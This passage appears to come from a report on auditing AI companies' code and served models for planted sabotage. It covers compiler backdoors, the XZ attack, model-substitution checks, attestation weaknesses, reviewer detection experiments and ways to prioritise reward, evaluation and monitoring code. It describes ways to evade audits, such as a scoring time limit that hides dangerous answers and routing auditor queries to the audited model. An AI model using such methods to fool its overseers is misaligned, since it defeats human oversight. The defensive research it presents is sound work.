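A single honest rebuilder is enough to expose a tampered build server like the one at SolarWinds. If five organisations rebuild a program independently, an intruder has to corrupt all five to go undetected. The Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous web use, adopted reproducible builds in 2013 for this reason, and volunteers have since made most of the Debian version of Linux reproducible.

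Anyone can rebuild public software. An AI company that keeps its source secret would have to give auditors the source and the build environment, and let them check hashes on the production servers. The Huawei centre asked for the source and build environment and spent years trying to get them in usable form. Huawei's test was also slightly weaker, since the rebuilt binary only had to be equivalent to the shipped one, not identical, and somebody had to decide which differences were harmless.

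### A backdoor that is in nobody's source code

Everyone who rebuilds a program may be using the same compiler. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could plant a backdoor that appears in no source code. His argument depends on the fact that developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and compile each new version with the previous one.

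An attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler adds a backdoor to the Unix login program when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker then compiles this source, installs the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source.

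The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But whenever anyone compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, the new compiler contains both changes again and puts the backdoor into every login program it compiles. Reproducible builds do not help, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same backdoored binary. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

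David Wheeler published a practical answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) and extended it in a doctoral dissertation in 2009. Wheeler's method needs a second compiler from an independent source. Let *A* be the suspect compiler binary, *s* its published source code and *T* the second compiler. The auditor first checks that *A* reproduces itself when it compiles *s*, and then does two compilations:

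A₁ = the result of compiling *s* with *T*

A₂ = the result of compiling *s* with A₁

A₁ will not be identical to *A*, because different compilers choose different instructions. But if *T* compiles *s* faithfully, A₁ does what *s* specifies. If *A* does too, both should produce exactly the same output when they compile the same source, so A₂ should match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's attack and *T* does not, A₂ will not contain the attack, and the two files will differ.

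*T* can be slow and can even have its own backdoors, as long as they do not affect this compilation in the same way. To pass the test, an attacker must corrupt both compilers in compatible ways without knowing which second compiler the auditor will choose. Wheeler used the method on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and also used it to detect a deliberate version of Thompson's attack in a Lisp compiler.

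A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If *s* contains a backdoor, A₂ will contain it too, but the backdoor must then be in the source code, where a reader has a chance of finding it.

### The release file that differed from the repository

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression programs included in many versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021 and gradually became one of the project's two maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, both with a backdoor.

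The contributor had split the backdoor between two places. The public repository held the harmful machine code, hidden in compressed files presented as tests of how the software handled damaged data. Nothing in the repository used that code. The script that extracted it was only in the release files, the packages of source code that Linux distributors download and build from. During a build, the script checked that it was running on the right kind of system, extracted the machine code and added it to the compression library.

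On some versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it by accident while measuring the speed of a database. Freund noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and that logins took about half a second longer than before. Freund traced the delay to the compression library and published the findings on 29 March 2024. By then the bad versions had reached several test releases of Linux but hardly any of the stable releases that most servers use.

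Rebuilding from the release file would not have exposed the backdoor, because every rebuilder would have got the same backdoored binary. An auditor had to compare the release file with the repository. This was hard because projects of this kind normally add generated scripts to their release files, and distributors were used to seeing differences. It is simpler to build directly from the repository, or to regenerate those scripts and check that they match. The test files would still be there, but nothing would extract the code hidden in them.

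### Auditing the finished program directly

If auditors could read the binary itself, they would depend much less on the vendor's account of how it was made. Decompilation, which reconstructs source code from machine code, used to be very slow because compilers discard most names and all comments. In October 2026, Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that a community of hobbyists who decompiled video games was closing because AI had made it too easy.

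Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, described using AI agents for three months to decompile a popular shooting game, aiming to recreate it accurately and completely. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identified the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009, and reported that 83 per cent of the rebuilt functions matched the original byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* listed other targets, including Photoshop and the software of bank mainframes. Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of the problems on a binary analysis test at the first attempt, up from 55.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

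Agents do well at this partly because they can check their own work. An agent writes source code for one function, compiles it with the compiler that the original developers used, and compares the result with the shipped binary. If every byte matches, the reconstructed source describes exactly what the shipped function does, and the auditor does not have to trust the AI that wrote it. The names and comments may still mislead, since the agent made them up. The functions that do not match, 17 per cent in Heumann's project, need separate study.

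An auditor in the Huawei centre's position could now decompile the software in a base station and compare it with the source code from headquarters. The same approach works for AI software that customers install, such as a coding agent. It is less useful for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, because outsiders never receive the binary. It also doesn't help with a model's weights, because they aren't compiled from source code.

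### Which model is being served

Auditors with access to the production file can easily check that it matches the weights they tested by comparing hashes. Someone who can only query the model over the internet has to infer from its answers whether it is the model the auditors tested.

Comparing answers word for word does not usually work. Models often choose words partly at random, and their answers can still vary with that randomness turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same question 1,000 times with randomness off and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that servers process requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

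The alternative is to compare many answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave answers with a different distribution. The test cannot distinguish deliberate tampering from a provider compressing the model to save money or setting it up differently.

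Statistical tests are also less reliable when the provider is trying to pass them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text struggled when the provider substituted another model for only some requests. A provider who recognised the auditor's questions could send those to the audited model and everything else to another, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. If someone has added a backdoor to a model while leaving its other answers unchanged, comparing ordinary answers will not reveal it.

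Cai and colleagues suggest using hardware to prove which model is running, a method called remote attestation. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash of it, and the program can then compute a hash of the weights it loads. The processor uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign both hashes and a random number sent by the user. The random number shows that the signature is new. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the audit report. Apple has used remote attestation since 2024 for the servers that run some of its AI features. It publishes the hash of each version of the server software in a public log, and its devices refuse to send data to a server whose software is not listed.

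Attestation is weakened by the fact that the company under audit usually has physical possession of the machines. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that less than $1,000 of equipment was enough to spy on the connection between a processor and its memory and extract keys that sign attestation statements. With these keys, an operator could claim to be running the audited model while running something else. Attestation is therefore much better evidence against a remote intruder than against a dishonest operator, unless someone independent guards the hardware.

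Auditors who hold a copy of the weights can also recompute some of the answers. *TOPLOC* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, has the provider store a compact record of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. A checker reruns the request and compares the calculations, allowing for small rounding differences. In the company's experiments, this method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Providers who want to keep their weights secret could supply a mathematical proof instead, but producing one is slow. *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

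Even a perfect check of a model's weights would miss changes to the rest of the system. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, then called xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. The company blamed an update to other code, which was live for about 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not involved. Neither change would have altered a hash of Grok's weights.

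To cover such changes, a provider would have to attest to the prompt, the filters, the serving software and the rules that decide which model answers which request. Any change to these would produce a new hash, and someone would have to decide whether the old audit still applies. This is manageable if the provider releases a new version every few months. But X's feed model keeps training on live data, so its weights may no longer match the audited hash by the time the auditors finish their report.

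## How often people find planted flaws by reading

Few experiments have measured how often readers find a flaw that someone hid on purpose. In one of the most informative, in 2007, Ka-Ping Yee, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Wagner, a professor there, planted flaws in a voting program and asked security experts to find them. Yee reported the results at the end of a dissertation, *Building Reliable Voting Machine Software*.

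### The Pvote experiment

Yee had designed the program, Pvote, to be easy to check. Voting machines usually need a lot of code to lay out ballots on the screen and read them aloud to blind voters. Pvote only shows images and plays sounds that officials prepare before the election, and records what the voter chooses. Yee wrote it in 460 lines of Python, one of the more readable programming languages.

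Yee and Wagner planted three flaws, which they rated easy, medium and hard to find. They put all three into one 100-line stretch of the file that responds to the voter's touches, moves between pages and keeps track of selections. The reviewers knew which 100 lines to read and knew that those lines contained at least one flaw.

In 2013 Wagner published a modified copy of the program so anyone could try the exercise. According to Wagner's instructions, reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), the experimenters had chosen a flaw that would survive "logic and accuracy testing". In this routine check, election officials cast practice ballots, usually with at least one vote for each candidate, and check that the totals are right. A flaw can survive this check only if it doesn't affect ordinary ballots. A hypothetical example is a program that loses a vote only when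 the voter picks a candidate, goes back two pages and then picks a different one. Officials who fill in each practice ballot from start to finish would not trigger this flaw.

Yee and Wagner explained the design to the reviewers, gave them a document arguing in detail that the original program was secure, and were available to answer questions. They also warned the reviewers to treat the two of them as adversaries who might lie, because insiders are a serious threat to voting systems. But to save time, they promised truthful answers to any question the reviewers could have settled mechanically, such as how a Python feature works.

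One reviewer found the medium flaw in 35 minutes and the easy one in 70. Two reviewers working together took more than four hours to find the easy flaw, and a later reviewer took 130 minutes. Nobody found the hard flaw, although the reviewers spent about 33 hours between them.

This is a poor result for such favourable conditions. In a real audit, nobody tells the readers which 100 lines to look at or promises them that something is there. The program was also short and tidy, so the readers did not have to separate the planted flaws from many ordinary mistakes. Wagner explained that the experimenters had built the program to be secure and added flaws only as an afterthought. Someone who planned a flaw from the beginning could write the surrounding code to hide it.

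Three flaws and a handful of reviewers are too few for a useful detection rate, and reviewers might have found a different hard flaw within an hour. But one example is enough to show that experts can miss a flaw in 100 lines of readable code after many hours of looking for it. The times also varied widely. The pair took more than three times as long as the fastest reviewer to find the same easy flaw. The reviewer who found two flaws found the "medium" one first, so examiners who plant flaws should be careful about relying on their own difficulty ratings.

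Wagner left part of the documentation out of the 2013 release because it included the original source code. Anyone who compared that code with the published copy using a standard tool would have immediately seen the change that introduced the flaw. Auditors who have an earlier version they trust should make this comparison before they read anything else. The comparison does not help if the flaw has been there from the start, or if nobody has examined an earlier version closely enough to trust it.

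### Why the reviewers doubted themselves

The Pvote reviewers had little confidence that they would catch malicious code in a real review, partly because of fatigue. To check even a short function, a reader has to work out every value each variable could have at each point, and after a few hours the reader is tempted to accept a line because it looks like thousands of others.

The reviewers also remarked on how easily they trusted a friendly author. An auditor normally depends on the developers for explanations, and it is hard to stay suspicious of helpful people. The arrangement about truthful answers is therefore worth copying. It let the reviewers ask about facts they could verify, while reminding them not to accept assurances that code was harmless.

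Trust in a tool can also influence reviewers. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, gave 72 master's students machine-generated repairs for seven real vulnerabilities in open-source software. On average the students recognised 43 per cent of the wrong repairs as wrong and 24 per cent of the correct ones as correct. The researchers then told them that some of the repairs came from a tool specialising in security. This was true for one group, but for the other group those repairs came from an ordinary tool.

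In both groups, more students chose the supposed security tool's repairs after hearing this, whether or not the repairs were right. Students who had been told the truth switched from a correct repair to a wrong one 17 times. The real security tool had produced a correct repair for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. Most of the students had never looked for vulnerabilities before, so professionals may be harder to sway. But a pull request from a coding model with an excellent reputation comes with a similar label, so a reviewer could reasonably ask not to see who or what wrote the code until they have read it.

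The Pvote reviewers were also concerned about misleading comments, the notes programmers write next to code to explain it. A reader who has just read that the next line checks a password is inclined to see a password check there. Names can mislead in the same way, as with the function in Huawei's code that had "safe" in its name and discarded the size limit. An auditor can remove the comments with a simple tool and read the code without them first. The auditor can also rename every function and variable, but this makes honest code much harder to understand. Careful explanations used to be weak evidence of a careful author because they took effort to write, but a coding model can now produce them for every function in seconds.

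### Reviewers who do not expect a flaw

The Pvote reviewers were experts looking for sabotage. Most code reviewers are ordinary developers with no particular reason to suspect it, and they miss even well-known problems.

In a 2021 experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of Java (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*). The code let employees buy extra days of holiday. Each participant saw one of two versions, neither of which checked what the user typed in.

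In one version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so a user could change what the database did by typing in part of a command. This flaw, called SQL injection, has been a standard example in security textbooks for years. The other version didn't check whether the number of days was negative, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying. This flaw is no harder to understand than SQL injection and about as easy to fix, but it doesn't have a well-known name.

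Of the 80 people who reviewed the code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65 per cent). Only 14 of the other 66 noticed the problem with negative numbers (21 per cent). The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the problem with negative numbers did. The other 60 people still did not find the flaw, although the code was only two pages long.

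That is discouraging for anyone looking for planted flaws, since a saboteur can avoid the textbook examples. Reviewers who found the SQL injection mostly explained that it was common or that they had seen it before. Those who found the negative-number flaw tended to say they always check a function's inputs. Asking what would happen for every possible input is slower than scanning for familiar patterns, but it can find a flaw the reader has never seen.

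The researchers also put an ordinary bug in the code to see whether participants were making an effort. About half found it. Eight of those who missed the negative numbers said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Overall, people who found the bug were not significantly less likely to find the vulnerability, so it was not a general distraction. Still, a saboteur could leave an obvious bug near a hidden flaw, hoping the reviewer would report the bug and stop looking.

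In *Less is More*, a follow-up experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested two ways to make reviewers more effective. They wrote 160 lines of Java to register website users and planted two vulnerabilities in the code. After a database error, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break. The researchers divided 150 participants into four groups, which all reviewed the same code.

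| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and a general checklist of 22 items | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and a checklist of 7 items made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

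Reviewers who were told to focus on security found 54 per cent of the flaws, while reviewers without the instruction found 12 per cent. That is a very large improvement for a sentence or two of instructions. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of flaws they found was about four and a half times as high.

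The checklists made no significant difference, even though both contained items pointing to these two flaws and the shorter one contained nothing irrelevant. A checklist for planted flaws would probably do worse, because whoever wrote it would have to guess what the saboteur had done.

Participants' explanations help account for the low numbers in the first group. One had focused on the code's structure and readability. Another wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment". A participant who missed the MD5 flaw despite the security instruction had assumed that another part of the software could change the setting. Reviewers of large codebases make such assumptions all the time, because they usually can't read everything a function depends on. The only person to find the logged password without being told to think about security worked at a bank that regularly emailed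 its staff about sensitive information in logs.

Less direct encouragement seems to have less effect. *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes a preregistered experiment in which researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves as having one of three identities before they reviewed code. The priming did not significantly change the reviews. Developers paid attention to security intermittently, and different developers noticed different things.

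Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success in either of the experiments by Braz and colleagues. Developers who often reviewed code did better in the first experiment, and both experiments gave some sign that developers did better if they routinely thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. Security specialists may do better still, since two security engineers who tried the 2022 exercise beforehand each found both flaws. In another experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and no one found all seven. The more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A manager who picks auditors by seniority, or by how many problems they report, may therefore not get the best ones. It would be better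 to test candidates on code with planted flaws.

Neither experiment by Braz and colleagues gives a false alarm rate for whole programs, because every participant received code with at least one vulnerability. Reviewers told to look for security problems may well also flag more sound code. If the instruction raised the detection rate from 12 to 54 per cent but also raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 40 per cent, a flag would be weaker evidence of a vulnerability, though a clean report would be somewhat stronger evidence that the code is sound.

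### Finding bad code in California

Experts have sometimes done much better than this on far larger systems. In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a "top-to-bottom review" of electronic voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Wagner co-led the review, and Yee worked on the Sequoia source code. *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007) reports that the reviewers found serious vulnerabilities in all three vendors' systems, and that federal testing had repeatedly missed them.

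Some of the flaws were simple. One manufacturer had used its own name as a password. Another product's method of encrypting a password was to add three letters to the end of it. Bishop and Wagner wrote that on some systems a voter could install malicious code in less than a minute while voting, and that the code could then spread to the county's central computers and from there to every other machine.

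The Sequoia system was the largest of the three, with over 800,000 lines of code in languages including C, Visual Basic and assembly code for two old processors. Eight people had about six weeks to examine it. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) explains that they chose the parts that mattered most for security and reliability instead of trying to read every line. They also used a commercial static analysis tool to find suspicious places in some of the software. They had no voting machines in their room in Berkeley, but they worked closely with a team in Santa Barbara that was trying to break into the real equipment.

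They found they could easily bypass the encryption in every case they examined. The secret keys were written into the software and were apparently the same in every machine Sequoia sold, so anyone who obtained one machine could extract the keys that protected elections elsewhere. A poll worker carrying a cartridge of results back to the county office could change the votes on it. In several places the code did not do what its comments and documentation described.

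Blaze and colleagues warn in the report that their method was "particularly unlikely" to discover deliberate, disguised flaws such as back doors. Matt Blaze, who led the Sequoia team, wrote on his own website that a vendor's back door, if properly disguised, would be "almost impossible to detect" (Blaze 2007, *California voting systems code review now released*).

The same group of people could find so much and still be so pessimistic because a reviewer of bad code succeeds by finding any serious flaw, while a reviewer looking for sabotage has to find a particular one. Suppose a codebase contains 100 serious mistakes and a team has a 3 per cent chance of noticing each of them, independently of the others. The team will find three on average, and has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If a saboteur has added one more flaw that is just as hard to see, the team's chance of finding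 it is still only 3 per cent, and a real saboteur would try to make it harder to see than the other flaws.

A long list of discovered flaws is therefore some evidence about the quality of the code, but very little evidence about how often the team detects planted flaws. It might even give the client too much confidence in the team. The same applies to the defects the Huawei centre found.

The California findings still helped Bowen decide whether counties should use Sequoia's machines, and she did not need to know whether anyone at the company was dishonest. Blaze pointed out that deliberate back doors would have been "largely superfluous" because ordinary mistakes already gave an attacker everything a back door could. An auditor who finds similar flaws in an AI company's permission system can recommend against relying on it without determining whether they were deliberate.

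As developers remove ordinary mistakes, an attacker has more reason to plant a flaw. A planted flaw is also easier to find in cleaner code, because reviewers are less likely to dismiss an odd line as ordinary sloppiness. Yet Pvote is about as clean as a working program gets, and reviewers still missed its hard flaw. The two results from 2007 are compatible, because experts quickly found something seriously wrong in a large, poorly written system but failed to find one specific flaw in a small, well-written one.

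### Reading code that an AI system wrote

Recent studies of people reviewing AI-written code mostly deal with ordinary defects, and suggest that reviewers are no more alert than before. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw immediately that the assistant's profile-update code took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the secure login session, so anyone could change anyone else's profile by editing one value. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and its answer included a type of attack the participant had not thought of.

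The remaining 12 either did not check the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Fourteen sessions are too few for a precise rate, but two out of 14 is close to the rate in the 2022 experiment's group that had no security instruction. These participants were also trying to finish a task, and an assistant had just done most of it for them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a much larger study, offers some reassurance about routine defects. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and examined whether lenient review was letting through more defects in AI-written code. If it was, developers should have had to repair their AI-written pull requests more often than their other ones.

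Within a week of these pull requests, the same developer submitted a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But they also submitted a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that these developers were busier. The remaining difference was 0.3 points, well within what chance would produce. The researchers call the result suggestive because they could not tell which files each fix had changed.

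Even a firm result of this kind would not cover hidden behaviour, because developers fix only what they notice. The company's figures could be the same whether or not one pull request in ten thousand contained a planted flaw.

Records of reviewers' comments have a similar limitation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares what people write about AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same public repositories, and separates comments that evaluate the code from those that do not. This can show whether people are reviewing the code or just approving it, but it cannot give a detection rate because nobody knows which pull requests contained flaws.

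### What carries over to AI codebases

The weaknesses these experiments found in human readers should carry over to AI codebases, since they do not depend much on the programming language. People find the flaws they are looking for, recognise famous flaws more easily than obscure ones, and read less carefully when they trust the author. An audit team can act on this with little effort by telling its readers that the code may contain sabotage, keeping the author's name and reputation from them, and giving them time to work through a function's possible inputs.

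The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Braz and colleagues recruited volunteers online and offered a five-dollar donation to charity as the reward. In the 2022 experiment, more than two thirds of the people who opened the study never finished it. Paid auditors with several days to spend might do considerably better. But the vulnerabilities were ordinary ones that nobody had tried to disguise, so the same reviewers might have done worse against a saboteur. The Pvote and Braz experiments also took place before capable AI reviewers existed, and an auditor today would use one.

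The code in these experiments also differed from an AI codebase. Its flaws let an outsider steal, cheat or change a vote, and someone trained in security knows to think about attackers. Sabotage in an AI codebase need not involve an outside attacker. Suppose a program that scores a model's safety tests skips any answer that takes more than a minute to generate, supposedly to save time. If the model's dangerous answers tend to be long, the model will look safer than it is. A reviewer checking for malicious input or broken encryption would find neither, and would need to know how the model behaves to see anything wrong with the time limit.

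Hidden non-cooperative behaviour is more like the negative holiday than SQL injection, so the lower detection rates are probably the better guide. The experiment by Shenoy and colleagues is an even closer match, and its auditors identified only about a quarter of what mattered. None of these results apply to a model's weights.

Repeating the Pvote experiment on modern code would not be expensive. The original used about 33 hours of experts' time on its hard flaw, and a large AI company could pay for that much time many times over before each release. Examiners could have a skilled programmer and a strong coding model each plant flaws in a few hundred lines of AI-written training or monitoring code. They could give some reviewers an untouched copy to count false alarms, and tell only half the reviewers which part of the code to read.

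## How long a full reading takes, and how to choose what to read

One person would need between three and 185 years to read a million lines of code once, depending on how closely they looked.

The lower figure assumes 200 lines an hour, a common recommendation for code review. The recommendation comes from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record how they work and check their own programs. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used records from two sets of these programs (371 and 246) to study how review speed affects defect removal. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* allows up to 500 lines an hour, but recommends giving a reviewer about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, because people find fewer defects per line in larger batches.

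At 200 lines an hour, one pass through a million lines takes 5,000 hours, or 2.8 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. Thirty-three people could finish in about a month, which a large AI company could easily afford. But the 200-line rate is recommended for developers looking for ordinary mistakes, often in programs they wrote themselves. The Pvote reviewers, who were looking for sabotage in a stranger's code, spent about 33 hours on 100 lines, or roughly 3 lines an hour, and still missed the hardest flaw. At that pace, a million lines would take about 333,000 hours, or 185 person-years.

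### How large the codebases are

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by leaving a debugging file in a public release. VentureBeat (2026) reported about 512,000 lines, and Nolan (2026) roughly 1,900 files. This was the code for one product, without the model or the code that trained it. The software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* had about 6.5 million lines in more than 1,000 repositories.

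| Codebase | Lines | Person-years at 200 lines an hour | Person-years at 3 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's feed, August 2026 release | 370,523 | 1.0 | 69 |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 512,000 | 1.4 | 95 |
| The company with 802 developers | 6.5 million | 18 | 1,200 |
| Linux kernel 7.2, code only | 32.4 million | 90 | 6,000 |

A codebase's line count depends on how the lines are counted. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by sk, compares four counting tools on the same version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most AI companies' servers. The totals ranged from 40.4 to 43.2 million lines. One tool did not recognise a type of file that describes hardware, and another counted every line of every file. About 32.4 million lines are code, and the rest are mostly comments and blank lines. An auditor who reports having read "60 per cent of the code" should therefore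 name the version and the tool.

Much of the kernel is also irrelevant to any particular machine. The drivers for AMD graphics hardware alone take up about 6.35 million lines, and a server without that hardware never loads them. An auditor who knows which machines the company uses can skip millions of lines.

### The code changes during the audit

Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reported that the kernel was growing by around 400,000 lines every two months. sk measured growth of 563,000 lines between versions 7.1 and 7.2. Reading only that net growth, at 200 lines an hour, would occupy nine or ten people full time. According to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026), developers made a record 19,671 commits (recorded changes) for version 7.4. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, thought AI might not be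 the only reason. Rudra's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (2026) mentions another reason, which is that people expect this version to receive long-term support.

Code is growing much faster at some AI companies. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share offering that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who used to contribute 50 lines a day would now contribute 2,250. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take more than 11 hours, so the engineer could not keep up with their own code, let alone review a colleague's.

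*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes how review changed at one company as monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 between early 2025 and April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and AI reviewers took over much of the work.

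Public projects show a similar decline. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent on the others. So an auditor can't assume that someone else has already read the code carefully.

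Whether an audit can keep up depends on how fast the auditors read and how fast the code changes. Five full-time readers cover about 150,000 lines a month at 200 lines an hour, so they need nearly seven months for a million lines. If 5 per cent of the lines change each month, spread evenly across the code, about 15 per cent of what they have read is out of date when they finish. Rereading that takes another month, during which a further 50,000 lines change. The backlog shrinks by two thirds with each round, and the readers catch up after a little over eight months in total.

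If more than 150,000 lines changed each month, the auditors would never catch up. If they read as slowly as the Pvote reviewers, the limit would be 2,250 lines a month. Auditors who can't keep up can freeze a copy and audit all of it, but by the time they finish, the company is running different code. The frozen copy is still useful as a baseline, since later auditors can concentrate on what has changed since.

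### Narrowing the list

Auditors can shorten this time only by deciding that most lines don't need a careful reading for the harm they are investigating. For example, a laboratory may want to know whether anyone has made its model look safer in tests than it is, as in the earlier example of a time limit that made the scoring program skip slow answers, which tended to be the dangerous ones.

The auditors first map what could cause that harm by listing every program, script and settings file that can affect the test questions, the model's answers, the grades or the final report, along with everyone who can edit them. They have to judge each item by its permissions instead of its name or purpose. Ranking software by purpose would have put XZ Utils near the bottom, but on some systems its library had all the permissions of the remote-login program.

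They then rank the parts by privilege, meaning what each part is allowed to change. In an AI codebase, four kinds of code usually come out on top:

- reward code, which scores a model's answers during training and so shapes how it behaves
- evaluation code, which decides whether the model passes its tests
- monitoring code, which decides what people find out about the model's actions
- deployment code and the secret keys that authorise a new version to go live

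A single line of reward code can do serious damage. In 2019 an accidental change at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward in an experiment while the researchers slept, and by morning the model had learned to write the kind of text that human raters had scored lowest. That mistake was easy to notice, but a saboteur could alter the reward by only 2 per cent on one subject, which would be harder to detect.

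Outside libraries are often the easiest large block of code to remove from the reading list. A tool can compare the company's copy of a library with the published release, file by file. If they match and the version has no known flaws, the auditors can leave the library to the wider group of people who use and check it. It may still contain a backdoor, as XZ did, so the report should list it as unread. The auditors need to read any lines that someone at the company has altered, because no outsider has had a chance to see them.

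The change history shows who wrote each line, when, and who approved it. Signs worth following up include a change described as a spelling correction that also alters a number, a thousand-line change approved within a minute, and a first contribution to the grading code from someone in an unrelated team. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79 per cent of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no outside review or comment. Developers who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A saboteur could take advantage of this, but auditors can use the history to identify exactly which changes were merged with little or no review.

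### Static analysis and data-flow tracing

Static analysis is automatic checking of code without running it. The simplest tools search for patterns. An auditor looking for sabotage might search for passwords written into the code, text that a program downloads and runs as instructions, checks of today's date, and code that detects whether a test is under way. All of these have innocent uses, so a match is only a reason to read the surrounding code.

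Data-flow tracing follows a value through a program. The auditor could start from the safety score in the final report and work backwards. The score is an average of grades, the grades come from a list of answers, and the program that builds the list drops any answer that took more than a minute. The one-minute limit comes from a file of performance settings. Few people would have thought of that file as part of the safety tests, but the trace shows that the auditor should read it. With Volkswagen's source code, the same method could have shown that the position of the steering wheel affected the emissions controls, which would have needed an explanation.

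No tool can trace every program perfectly. A tool built to miss few paths reports many that can never occur, and a more selective one misses some that can. Python, the main language of AI research, makes tracing harder because a program can choose which function to call while it is running. Traces also tend to end when a value leaves the program, for instance to be stored in a database. A saboteur can break a trace on purpose by writing a value to a file and reading it back elsewhere, so a broken trace in privileged code is a reason to look more closely. Tracing also stops at the model's weights. It can show that a reward function influenced training, but not what the model learned from it.

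Within the privileged code, auditors can ask what would happen if someone changed a single line, and mutation testing automates part of this. The tool makes one small change, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", runs the developers' tests, and records whether any fail, then undoes the change and tries another. If it can reverse a comparison in the grading code and every test still passes, a saboteur could probably do the same unnoticed, so auditors should read such lines most slowly.

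### From a million lines to a reading list

For the laboratory with the doubtful safety tests, the whole process might go like this (the figures are invented):

| Step | Lines remaining | Hours to read at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The whole codebase | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
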